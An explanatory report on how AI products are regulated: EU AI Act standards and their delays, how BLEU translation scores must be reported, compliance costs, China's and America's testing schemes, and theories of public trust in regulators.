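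The draft also covers companies that build on somebody else's general-purpose model. A company that makes a grader this way would need criteria for choosing the model's supplier, would have to monitor the supplier's performance, and would remain responsible for the finished product. It would also have to review the consequences of changes, including unintended ones. This matters for language systems because a supplier's update can alter how a product handles dialect even when the product's maker has changed nothing.

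The draft is much weaker than the 2021 proposal on public consultation. Tan and colleagues wanted representatives of affected people to help choose what to test. Under the draft, a provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, since requirements use "shall". A company could therefore choose its dimensions and limits without consulting any students.

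ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, already existed, and companies can be certified against it. The Commission still ordered a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the Act's. The JRC explains that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect individuals from the product. For example, a company could manage the risk to its reputation from a faulty grader quite well without doing much for the students.

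The gaps are also practical. In a July 2026 webinar, the British standards body BSI (2026) compared the duties in Article 17 with the provisions of ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent to the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents, and companies can choose which of its data controls to apply. The draft of EN 18286 defines "quality" as compliance with the AI Act, without reference to customers' expectations.

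### Logs and instructions

When Facebook's tool mistranslated the Palestinian worker's greeting, outsiders could only guess at the cause. Good logs would at least let investigators establish which version of a system was running and what it did. The draft standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's behaviour from its automatic logs to check whether it matched the version the provider put on the market and whether it was operating within its intended purpose.

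The draft's logging requirements vary by product. The provider decides how much traceability a system needs by answering a table of questions about the hazardous situations it has identified. One question is whether the harm in any of those situations would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep its logs long enough for people to identify the harm and trace its source. For an essay grader, this could mean keeping records well beyond the exam, since a student may learn only months later that a low mark cost them a university place.

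Providers also have to decide which events to log. The draft covers events that help people analyse a hazardous situation, signs that someone has substantially modified the system, and information the provider and deployer need to monitor it in use. One such event is a change in the accuracy of the system's predictions. But a system cannot log its own mistakes unless something reveals them. If an AI scribe writes down the wrong drug, the note will look ordinary in the log until a clinician compares it with what the doctor prescribed.

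A companion draft, on transparency, is meant to support Article 13. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its scope only in general terms, as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The JRC brief is more specific about what the standard should contain. Deployers should learn how the system works, what it does well and badly, and which circumstances could create risks, in enough detail to oversee and correct it. The information must also be understandable to its intended audience. The JRC suggested building on an international taxonomy of transparency, since published as ISO/IEC 12792, and focusing the European work on the form and purpose of the documents that providers must produce.

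### How to report a translation score

Unlike these drafts, two international projects deal specifically with language systems. Davenport described both in September 2025. ISO/IEC 23281 sorts the work of language systems into eight groups of tasks, such as identifying authors, interacting with users and generating text. ISO/IEC 23282 covers how to evaluate systems on those tasks. Its scope includes requirements on how evaluators apply each metric, according to StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282 AI*. Luxembourg's standards authorities noted in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) that ISO/IEC 23282 was still under development in July 2026.

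Even simple tasks are hard to test. In language identification, a system decides which language from a list a text is in. The provider chooses the list, so someone has to decide whether Flemish and Dutch are two languages or one. Someone also has to decide how long the test samples should be. Davenport can tell English from French in five words, but telling American from British English is much harder, and the working group did not yet know how to design the test.

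For translation the draft includes BLEU, a common measure of how closely a system's output matches the wording of a reference translation by a person. BLEU counts how many of the output's single words also appear in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and usually four words. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares that match, then:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

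The brevity penalty lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference. People usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is "Take two tablets every day before breakfast with water" and a system produces "Take ten tablets every day before breakfast with water". The lengths are equal, so there is no penalty. Eight of the nine words match, as do six of the eight pairs, five of the seven triples and four of the six sequences of four:

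(8/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.75, or a BLEU score of 75

If the evaluator had counted only single words and pairs, the same output would have scored 82. A bare BLEU score is therefore hard to interpret, and the draft seen in Davenport's presentation would make anyone who reports one state:

- how many reference translations they compared with each output
- whether capital letters affected the match
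- how they divided the text into words or smaller units, which must be the same for the output and the reference
- whether they reduced words to their stems or dictionary forms, and by what method
- whether they replaced rare words with a single marker for "unknown"
- whether they ignored anything, such as punctuation or very common words
- the longest sequence they counted
- how they averaged the results over a whole dataset.

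These rules let buyers compare two translation systems fairly, which they cannot do when each company calculates the score in its own way. The rules do not establish that either system is good enough. A provider could comply with all of them and report a score of 8, although readers do not usually recognise output scoring below 10 as a translation.

The draft includes some guidance on interpreting BLEU scores. Readers usually perceive output above 40 as high-quality, and typical scores for news in well-resourced languages are between 30 and 45. But scores are usually lower for languages with many word forms, even when readers think the translations are just as good. If a regulator made 40 the pass mark for all languages, it might reject good translations into Finnish. It would also accept systems that sometimes make dangerous errors. BLEU gives the number of tablets no more weight than the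 word "water", so the invented sentence about tablets scored 75 even though it multiplied the dose by five.

Probably the best evidence for the process position is that the people writing a standard for language systems, who know BLEU, the most common translation metric, well, have specified how to report it without setting a minimum score. A pass mark based on a different test might still work. A hospital could test specifically for changes in drug names and doses, which would be a much better guide than BLEU to the risk to patients.

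### Where the standards stand

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. To save time, the two bodies decided to let some drafts skip the final formal vote after a positive public consultation. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version of the standard, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains.

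The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Its preamble gives the late standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as grading and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted to link the start to the readiness of supporting measures, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text sets fixed dates. Providers will have to comply with Article 15 in December 2027 even if there is no standard for it by then.

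The EU AI Act has one harmonised standard so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month. The Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, and its recommended code of practice for those models gives no presumption of conformity. In November the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

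The standard most relevant to failures like the mistranslated greeting is among the least advanced. Accuracy and robustness used to share Part 2 of the prEN 18229 series, but in 2026 the drafters split the series into five parts and renumbered it. Robustness is now Part 5, and its entry in *AI trustworthiness framework*, on the website of the German standards body DIN, lists a start date of 4 August 2026.

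| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | At enquiry since 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | DIN lists an English draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Under development |
| 4 | Accuracy | Under development |
| 5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026; DIN lists no draft |

EN 18286 took about a year to get from its enquiry draft to the Official Journal. At that pace, the robustness draft would have to reach enquiry by about the end of 2026 for providers to have a harmonised standard when the first high-risk rules apply. The drafters can build on ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, but the timetable still looks very tight.

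### China's pass rates

China has shown that a government can set numerical requirements for general-purpose chatbots. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a national standard on the subject followed in 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from politically forbidden content to discrimination and breaches of privacy, and test the service on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable.

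The document also required a service to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

These are real pass marks, but they mostly concern whether an answer's content is permitted and do not measure whether a chatbot works equally well for someone who writes in dialect. The provider also wrote its own questions, so one company's 90 per cent might be much easier to achieve than another's. A fixed number proves little when the provider controls the test, and the Chinese and European approaches are similarly weak in this respect.

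### Following the process and still selling a poor system

Critics of process regulation object that a company could follow every procedure and still sell a bad essay grader. It could set a lenient limit, test the grader carefully, record a poor result that falls within the limit, and disclose it in instructions that no teacher reads. The Act lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most uses on the high-risk list, including education, so students could receive their marks before any outside body had looked at the limit.

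Supporters can reply that the Act regulates more than procedure. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness in the product itself, so an authority could decide that a grader whose score falls by 20 per cent is illegal even if its paperwork is perfect. EN 18286 would not protect the maker, because it relates to quality management under Article 17. The records would also help the authority, since the maker would have to hand over its test plan, limit and results.

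This is a good answer, but it still depends on the missing number, because an authority cannot call a 20 per cent drop inappropriate without some idea of what would be appropriate. If no standard sets a threshold, officials or judges will have to decide on one for each product, perhaps after the harm has happened, and companies will not know it in advance. The JRC's solution, a standard that requires providers to prove their thresholds are suitable, would help only if it included clear criteria for what counts as proof.

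Combining the two approaches seems more promising than process rules alone. General standards could require every provider to assess risks, keep logs and report results in a comparable form. Separate standards could set minimum scores for uses where people can agree on what the task is and which errors are serious. The JRC expects general requirements to have additions for particular sectors and types of system, including language systems, which would allow this combination. People still disagree about whether the maker or somebody else should decide how much failure is acceptable.

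Process rules could still make systems safer even without a common pass mark. A company that must test for foreseeable problems may find some it would otherwise have missed, and an employee may hesitate to sign a document accepting that an AI medical scribe will sometimes record the wrong drug. Nobody can yet measure the size of this effect under the AI Act, because its high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

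There is even less evidence that these rules will increase public trust, although the Commission maintains that harmonised standards "foster trust and market acceptance". Most of the paperwork is not for the public. The draft of EN 18286 requires companies to write their quality management documents for auditors and to keep them available for the authorities. If a program grades a student's essay, the student would normally not see those documents or the instructions that came with the program.

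## The case for waiting or keeping standards voluntary

Some people accept that language systems fail in harmful ways but still oppose binding minimum standards, at least for now. They argue that nobody yet knows which tests are good, that compliance would cost small companies the most, and that lawsuits, bad publicity and demanding customers may improve products sooner than a regulator could. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

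### Choosing the wrong test

A bad test does more damage once the law requires it. Suppose a regulator had required every translation system to reach a minimum score on BLEU, the measure on which an invented translation scored 75 points despite stating five times the right dose. Developers would have worked on raising their BLEU scores, certifiers would have built a business on checking them, and hospitals would have written the minimum into contracts. When a better test appeared, all of them would have had a reason to keep the old one. With a voluntary standard, a company that finds a better test can switch to it immediately.

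The European Commission conceded part of this point in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. It noted that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate, and treated this as a reason to let providers check many high-risk systems themselves. It also assumed that a large set of harmonised standards could be ready in three to four years, but more than five years later there is only one.

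Companies have also had trouble working out how to show that they comply. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, with five to 4,000 employees. The organisations included the model developer Mistral, the defence company Helsing, and firms in healthcare, finance, education and law. Interviewees were unsure what evidence would prove that a model was robust or that they had tested it properly for bias. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which methods an assessor would accept for validating the system's performance.

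Kilian and colleagues nevertheless want more pass marks. For some requirements they prefer standards that set a threshold and let each company decide how to reach it, because rules that prescribe a method often stifle innovation. They add that the committees would need more technical experts to write such standards. Two of the three authors work for CertifAI, which sells AI testing and would presumably gain from testable thresholds. A company can consistently want both a later deadline and a clear threshold.

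Supporters of binding standards reply that a bad test can be revised. In its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), the European Commission promised a review five years after the law began to apply, and standards bodies can publish new editions sooner. But revision may be slow. Kilian and colleagues cite a median of 28.5 months between a request for a European standard and its completion, and their interviewees thought that putting a single standard into practice typically takes another 12 months. If a replacement took as long, companies would keep using a bad test for more than three years after somebody asked for a better one. We don't yet have data on how well revision works for the AI Act's standards, since the first is only a few months old.

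### What compliance costs

Much of the cost of complying with a standard does not depend on how many customers a company has. If compliance cost €100,000 a year, a company with annual sales of €1 million would spend 10 per cent of its revenue on it, while a company with sales of €100 million would spend 0.1 per cent.

The Commission's impact assessment estimated what the AI Act would cost for an average system, which it assumed would cost €170,000 to develop.

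| Requirement | Maximum cost per system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Provider |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Provider |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Provider |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Provider, if it does not already do this work |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Deployer |

These add up to €29,277, or 17 per cent of the development cost, and DataGuidance put that percentage in its headline, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. The Commission preferred a figure of €6,000 to €7,000. It left out human oversight, which the deployer pays for, and robustness, which it assumed companies already ensure because their products have to work. It then cut the remaining costs by about a third to account for work companies would do anyway. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI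 Act?*, warn that the Commission and the study it relied on count costs differently, and that some critics had missed this.

The assumption about robustness matters most for language systems. A company that has never tested its essay grader on colloquial grammar is not already doing this robustness work, and a minimum standard is meant to reach such companies. Adding the €10,733 brings its cost to roughly €17,000 or €18,000, about 10 per cent of the development budget. A required outside review of the system's documents would add another €3,000 to €7,500. For comparison, the Commission put the conformity assessment of a laptop at about €25,000.

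A larger dispute concerned the cost of the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Commission staff said they had left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such a system, according to Wired's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000. A year later the German MEP Voss (2022) wrote that setting up the system would cost "at least" €400,000, the figure the Center had given as a maximum.

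The think tank CEPS (2021), which had worked on the original study, corrected the figure. It had estimated that a completely new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and only a company without an existing system would pay the full amount. That is still a serious expense for a start-up, and more than the whole assumed cost of developing the product.

The companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed gave similar figures. Providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20 per cent of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company put certification at more than €200,000, and legal technology firms reported €200,000 to €300,000 a year. These are mostly forecasts, made before the standards existed by companies with an interest in lighter rules. They also cover a company's annual costs, so they do not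 directly contradict the Commission's figure of €7,000 for one system. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), another interview study, found that companies were broadly positive about the Act, although providers of high-risk systems had trouble finding out how to comply.

Compliance costs are a much smaller burden for large developers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculated that compliance would add between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent to the capital cost of building a general-purpose model, even assuming high salaries and a failed first evaluation.

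Small companies also have less influence over what the standards require. According to Kilian and colleagues, large enterprises dominate the committees, many of them American technology and consulting firms. Most of the small and medium-sized providers they interviewed took part "rarely" or "irregularly", and some called the discussions one-sided. Reading the standards could also be expensive, since about 35 were in preparation and a standard typically costs €100 to €300. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards must be free to read, but two international standards bodies then sued the Commission to protect their copyright.

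The usual reply to the cost argument is that the requirements are proportionate. The Act imposes them only on high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications, so most small companies would pay nothing. The Act does not exempt small companies that make high-risk systems, because even a tiny firm's software can affect millions of people.

This reply depends on the share of AI systems that are high-risk, and estimates of that share differ. Kilian and colleagues cite one study that classed at least 18 per cent of 106 AI systems as high-risk, and a survey of 113 AI companies that put the share at 33 per cent. The reply is also a stronger defence of the EU's approach than of the appliance-style minimum that Tan and colleagues proposed, which would cover low-risk products too. The Commission estimated that extending its requirements to every AI application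 would raise total compliance costs from €100–500 million to about €3 billion.

### What Europe gained by waiting

Most of the companies in the 2025 interviews thought the original deadline of August 2026 was impractical. Kilian and colleagues expected the standards to appear only six to eight months before the deadline, and recommended a delay of at least a year and far fewer standards. The EU has since given providers of grading, recruitment and other listed systems another 16 months to comply. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay, though from August they still had to tell customers about their use of chatbots.

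The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but she regards the delay as mostly cosmetic. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the main problems lie in how the EU designed the rules. The same standards are supposed to work for healthcare, policing and education, so one that suits a hospital may mean little to a school. Too few assessment bodies are qualified to check products that fall under several EU laws at once. Companies that join a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing products under official supervision, are protected from fines but remain liable for any harm they cause. Despite the delay, companies that were unsure in 2026 which rules applied to them may be just as unsure in 2027.

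Raposo credits the EU with some real changes, such as a simpler procedure for products that need several assessments and a new EU-wide sandbox that gives small firms priority. But she doubts these changes will work without enough qualified assessors and clear roles for the authorities. She also argues more broadly that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it, which weakens the claim that delay protects small firms.

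The timetable for the robustness standard supports her criticism. If companies need 12 months to adopt a standard, they would have needed this one by the start of December 2026, when it was still at an early stage. The quality management standard, EN 18286, arrived in time.

Late standards are also only part of the reason for the delay. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli points out that the Act can legally apply without them, because companies can show compliance in other ways, but that it needs national authorities to enforce it. Waiting longer for the science would not have led governments to name those authorities. Many missed the August 2025 deadline to do so, the head of a trade association for assessment companies told Euronews (*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025).

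Meanwhile, people graded or screened by these systems go without the protection. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that the EU reopened important safeguards before they had started to apply, when it could have put the effort into guidance, standards and enforcement.

### Lawsuits, reputation and buyers' own tests

Companies already have reasons to fix their products. The maker of an essay grader that marks down dyslexic students risks a lawsuit, bad press and lost contracts. A school can also run the grader on last year's essays before buying it, without waiting for a committee to agree on a test.

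Some companies outside the high-risk category plan to follow the high-risk standards anyway, according to Kilian and colleagues. They want to reassure customers and limit their liability, and legal technology firms hope compliance will help them win clients. This is some evidence that voluntary standards can spread. But these companies plan to follow standards written to support a binding law, so it is hard to know what they would have done without that law.

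The Commission considered a voluntary label in 2021 but chose binding rules, partly because it could not predict how many companies would apply for the label. However, its low estimate of the cost of binding rules depends on the same market forces that opponents of regulation rely on. A compulsory robustness test would cost companies little and change little if they already test without being told to, but it would cost more and catch more failures if they don't. Opponents therefore can't easily argue both that the market already takes care of robustness and that requiring it would be ruinously expensive.

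The best reply to this argument is that the people harmed by a failure often did not choose the system. The Palestinian worker arrested in 2017 did not choose to have the police rely on an automatic translation, and students do not choose their school's grading software. They can't switch to another system, and they may never learn that a system made a mistake, which makes it hard to sue. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) found that civil liability rules did not deal adequately with AI, partly because the systems are opaque, though that finding is now more than five years old.

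More direct evidence comes from Ontario, where the purchasing agency approved AI scribes that had recorded the wrong drug in the agency's own tests. Patients, who had no part in the decision, bore the risk. This one purchase shows that a buyer can have the right information and still not act on it, though not that buyers usually ignore their own tests.

### The American framework

The US government chose a nominally voluntary approach for the most capable models. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It tells officials to develop a classified way to measure how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers can then give the government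 access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests concern hacking (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). As far as is known, they would not show whether a phone line understands callers who speak Spanish, so the framework is not a voluntary version of the robustness standards discussed here.

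Critics with different politics doubt that the current system is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it involuntary licensing in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion. In June the government temporarily withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. According to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*, OpenAI did so under government pressure and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

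The government has continued to keep the details secret. In September it reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. But in November it declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

There are good reasons to keep parts of a test secret, especially one that measures hacking. Tan and colleagues also wanted hidden test sentences, but with a published metric and pass mark. The American framework hides the metrics from outsiders as well as the test contents. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big AI companies have read the rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer gains little from a voluntary scheme if only its larger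 rivals know what the government is looking for.

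## The case that trust depends on institutions

Some people believe that the public cannot judge AI products one by one, so a pass mark or certificate affects trust only if people trust the authority behind it. They compare trust in AI to trust in air travel. Passengers board a plane without reading its maintenance records because they assume that somebody qualified has checked it and had the power to ground it. Few people would read the American testing framework either, even if the government published it.

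### Users and the public

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) sets out this position in detail. It first distinguishes users from the public. A teacher who chooses an essay grader is a user. She can compare its marks with her own and stop using it. The student whose essay it marks is a member of the public, a person without technical training who is subject to the system and may not know it exists.

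Much research on trust in AI borrows a model of how colleagues come to trust each other. First you form a belief about whether a colleague is able, well-meaning and principled. Then you decide whether to accept the risk of relying on them, and finally you act on that decision. Knowles and Richards argue that the public has difficulty at every stage.

- **Belief.** The student lacks the expertise to assess the grader, let alone every other AI system in her life. If she doesn't notice when she is dealing with one, experience can't correct her beliefs either.
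- **Decision.** She would need to understand the risks. Whether AI is good for society is also a different kind of question from whether a colleague will finish a task.
- **Action.** She has nothing to decide, because the school has already chosen the grader.

Public distrust therefore puts little commercial pressure on companies, which is a problem for anyone who expects the market to make voluntary standards work.

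### AI as an institution

Sociologists had already studied how people cope with depending on strangers and organisations they cannot check. Knowles and Richards draw on the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that people in modern societies often trust a whole system, such as medicine or the law, without assessing each person in it. People assume that the system has its own ways of keeping its members trustworthy.

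Knowles and Richards call the equivalent for AI "AI-as-an-institution". The term covers the rules for AI and the people and resources that enforce them, and explicitly excludes the companies that make or use AI. If companies keep releasing harmful systems, the institution has failed to regulate them.

One account, following Giddens, divides an institution into three parts. Domination is the power to make others comply, such as a regulator's power to ban a product. Legitimation is the set of norms that members must follow, which people learn partly by seeing offenders punished. Signification is the set of symbols people recognise, such as a doctor's white coat. Trust grows when the three fit together. A ban on unfair graders would have little effect if no agency could enforce it, or if nobody agreed on what "unfair" meant.

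Most people learn about an institution from the behaviour of its representatives, which sociologists call facework. For AI, these representatives include companies, lawmakers and regulators. The table lists Knowles and Richards' examples of behaviour that should build or erode trust.

| Part of the institution | Should build trust | Should erode trust |
|---|---|---|
| Domination (power) | Stressing that people control AI; mentioning records that outside auditors check | Grand promises about future AI; explaining to the public how a system works inside |
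| Legitimation (norms) | Publicising good systems and the removal of bad ones; displaying a certificate and stressing how rigorous the process was | Hiding bad systems; many companies certifying themselves |
| Signification (meaning) | Saying what "trustworthy" means and relating it to public concerns | Giving only technical reasons for trust; dwelling on disagreements about what fairness means |

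Knowles and Richards warn that a company that explains its model to the public may imply that people must understand the model in order to be safe. They would prefer a system in which people need no technical knowledge to live "unconcerned and unharmed" by AI. They still want the public to be able to challenge AI in court, because lawsuits help establish what is acceptable.

### What a certificate must show

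On this account, certification can build trust if it represents a genuine audit. The auditors must be independent of the company, have the expertise to understand how it built the system, and have the authority to act on what they find. A company that displays the certificate should emphasise how credible the process was.

Auditors also need documents to examine. Researchers often compare documents about AI systems to nutrition labels, but Knowles and Richards doubt that most people could use such documents to make informed decisions. They want companies to write them for auditors, in a common format that connects test results to legal and ethical requirements. They also propose a collection of precedents, similar to case law, recording which systems auditors have found trustworthy or untrustworthy and why. An auditor who had to decide whether a 20 per cent drop in a grader's score was acceptable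 could then look up earlier decisions.

The certificate should cover the whole system, because that is what affects people. A biased component may do no harm if a teacher catches its mistakes, and a sound component can end up in a bad product. Tan and colleagues also wanted to test complete systems.

By these criteria, much of the EU AI Act's conformity assessment would do little to build public trust. The maker of an essay grader can assess its own product, which is close to the self-certification that Knowles and Richards say erodes trust. An authority can inspect the maker's records later, but this would build trust only if the public could see it happening.

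*The Sanction of Authority* is a theoretical paper. Its main claim, that people distrust AI because they see nobody guaranteeing that it is safe, is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment or survey to test it. The paper also mentions other causes of distrust, including science fiction, companies' exaggerated marketing and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data in political campaigns. A good regulator could do something about such scandals but little about the influence of science fiction.

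### Trust in the wrong authority

People can also trust an authority that does not deserve it. Ontario's purchasing agency had official standing and a formal procedure for approving AI scribes, but it gave accuracy very little weight in its scoring. A doctor who trusted a scribe because it was on the approved list was following authority, as this position expects, but was badly informed about the scribe's accuracy.

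The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should want more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy. She has long criticised the idea that society simply needs more trust, including in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. To place trust well, people need evidence they can understand and check, so that they can judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. A campaign that made everyone trust AI scribes would fail by her standard if the scribes still recorded the wrong drugs.

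This view can be reconciled with Knowles and Richards, who want to relieve the public of judging AI, if people judge the regulator instead. A student can't evaluate a worst-case robustness score, but she can find out whether the regulator has ever withdrawn a grader from sale, who pays it, and whether students who complained got their marks corrected. Most people will probably rely on journalists and campaigners to check these things for them.

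In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology regulation at Oxford, argue that the Act mistakenly treats AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they conclude that this idea of trust is too simple and that the EU is overselling what its law can achieve. They are unsure that the law can produce public trust at all, and they warn that people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

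The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", and the provider normally makes that judgement first. Suppose a school board accepts that an automated grader will misgrade one essay in 200, because tired teachers do worse. That risk may well be acceptable, but a student could still have good reason not to trust the grader, for instance if nobody will re-mark her essay when it is misgraded.

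Defenders of the Act could answer that a law has to regulate something officials can assess, and that officials can assess risk more easily than trust. This is a reasonable defence of the Act as a safety law, but it does not support the claim that meeting the Act's requirements will make people trust AI.

### A model of users, developers and regulators

If trust depends on regulators, they need a reason to do their job. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, studied this problem with evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy whichever behaviour is paying off best for others in their position. Their model has three groups, and each member of a group has two options:

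- Users either trust an AI system and use it, or do neither.
- Developers either follow the safety rules, which costs extra, or break them.
- Regulators either enforce the rules, which also costs money, or don't bother.

Each round brings together one user, one developer and one regulator. The table shows their payoffs when the user trusts the system, using values from one set of simulations. Use of the system is worth 4 to each of them. Compliance lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and punishment lowers it by 1.5. Enforcement lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5, and by another 0.5 if it has to punish someone. The factor ε sets how much of the benefit users keep when the system is unsafe, and it is negative if an unsafe system leaves them worse off than having none.

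| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Breaks rules | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Breaks rules | Does not enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

A developer does better by complying if the regulator enforces the rules (3.5 against 2.5), and by breaking them if it doesn't (4 against 3.5). But the regulator always earns more by doing nothing. If x is the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who comply, c the cost of enforcement and v the extra cost of punishment, then:

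regulator's gain from enforcing = −c − x(1 − y)v

This is never positive, so regulators stop enforcing and developers stop complying. Heavier penalties for developers do not help, because nobody imposes them. Users' choices then depend on ε. They all use unsafe AI if it is still somewhat useful to them, and none of them use it if it harms them. When they all use it, the model ends with complete trust and no safety, which is the outcome O'Neill warns about.

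Alalawi and colleagues tried two solutions. In one, the government rewards a regulator for each unsafe developer it catches. With the values above, a reward of more than 1 makes it worth punishing a developer who breaks the rules. But once most developers comply, there is almost nobody to catch, so regulators relax and developers start breaking the rules again. In some simulations this cycle continued indefinitely while users went on trusting, and in others trust never developed.

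In the second solution, users know each regulator's reputation and refuse to use a system if its regulator is lax. A lax regulator now earns nothing, while one that enforces the rules on a compliant developer earns 3.5. The payoffs imply that trust, compliance and enforcement can last if two conditions hold:

- the penalty for breaking the rules is greater than the cost of compliance
- the income a regulator gets when people use AI is greater than the cost of enforcement.

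In the simulations where enforcement cost 5 instead of 0.5, the second solution failed because a regulator would have spent 5 to earn 4. If unsafe AI was still useful to people, selective users were worse off than trusting ones, because they refused systems that would have done them some good. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments pay for expertise in testing AI and publish information that helps people tell good regulators from bad ones.

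The model does not explain how trust would begin. If hardly anyone trusts AI, even a diligent regulator pays for enforcement and earns nothing, so it has no reason to start. Someone outside the model, such as a government, would have to fund enforcement at first, perhaps for several years.

The model's users also differ from the public that Knowles and Richards describe, because they can refuse to use AI and lose only its benefits. A school choosing a grader can do this, but a student cannot. She could complain, vote or sue, but the model includes none of these options. The regulator in the model earns money only when people adopt AI, so it is more like a private certifier funded by fees than an agency funded by taxes. The model also makes the large assumption that users learn a regulator's reputation accurately and for free.

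Alalawi and colleagues list other simplifications. Users cannot choose between products, companies cannot move to a country with weaker rules, and the model does not fully capture the race between AI companies. They also want researchers to test the model's predictions against real behaviour. The model is useful for showing that stiff penalties are not enough when enforcers gain nothing by enforcing, but it can't predict how much trust a real regulator would create.

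### Who writes Europe's standards

A standard's authority comes partly from the people who write it. For the EU AI Act, they are the experts on JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. In their drafts, they can decide, for example, how a company must justify a robustness threshold, and such decisions affect people who will never hear of the committee.

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published *Bias baked in*, a report on the committee. The report argues that companies were writing the rules for their own products in private. The group found that 55 per cent of the 143 members it identified represented corporate interests, a figure also covered in Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025).

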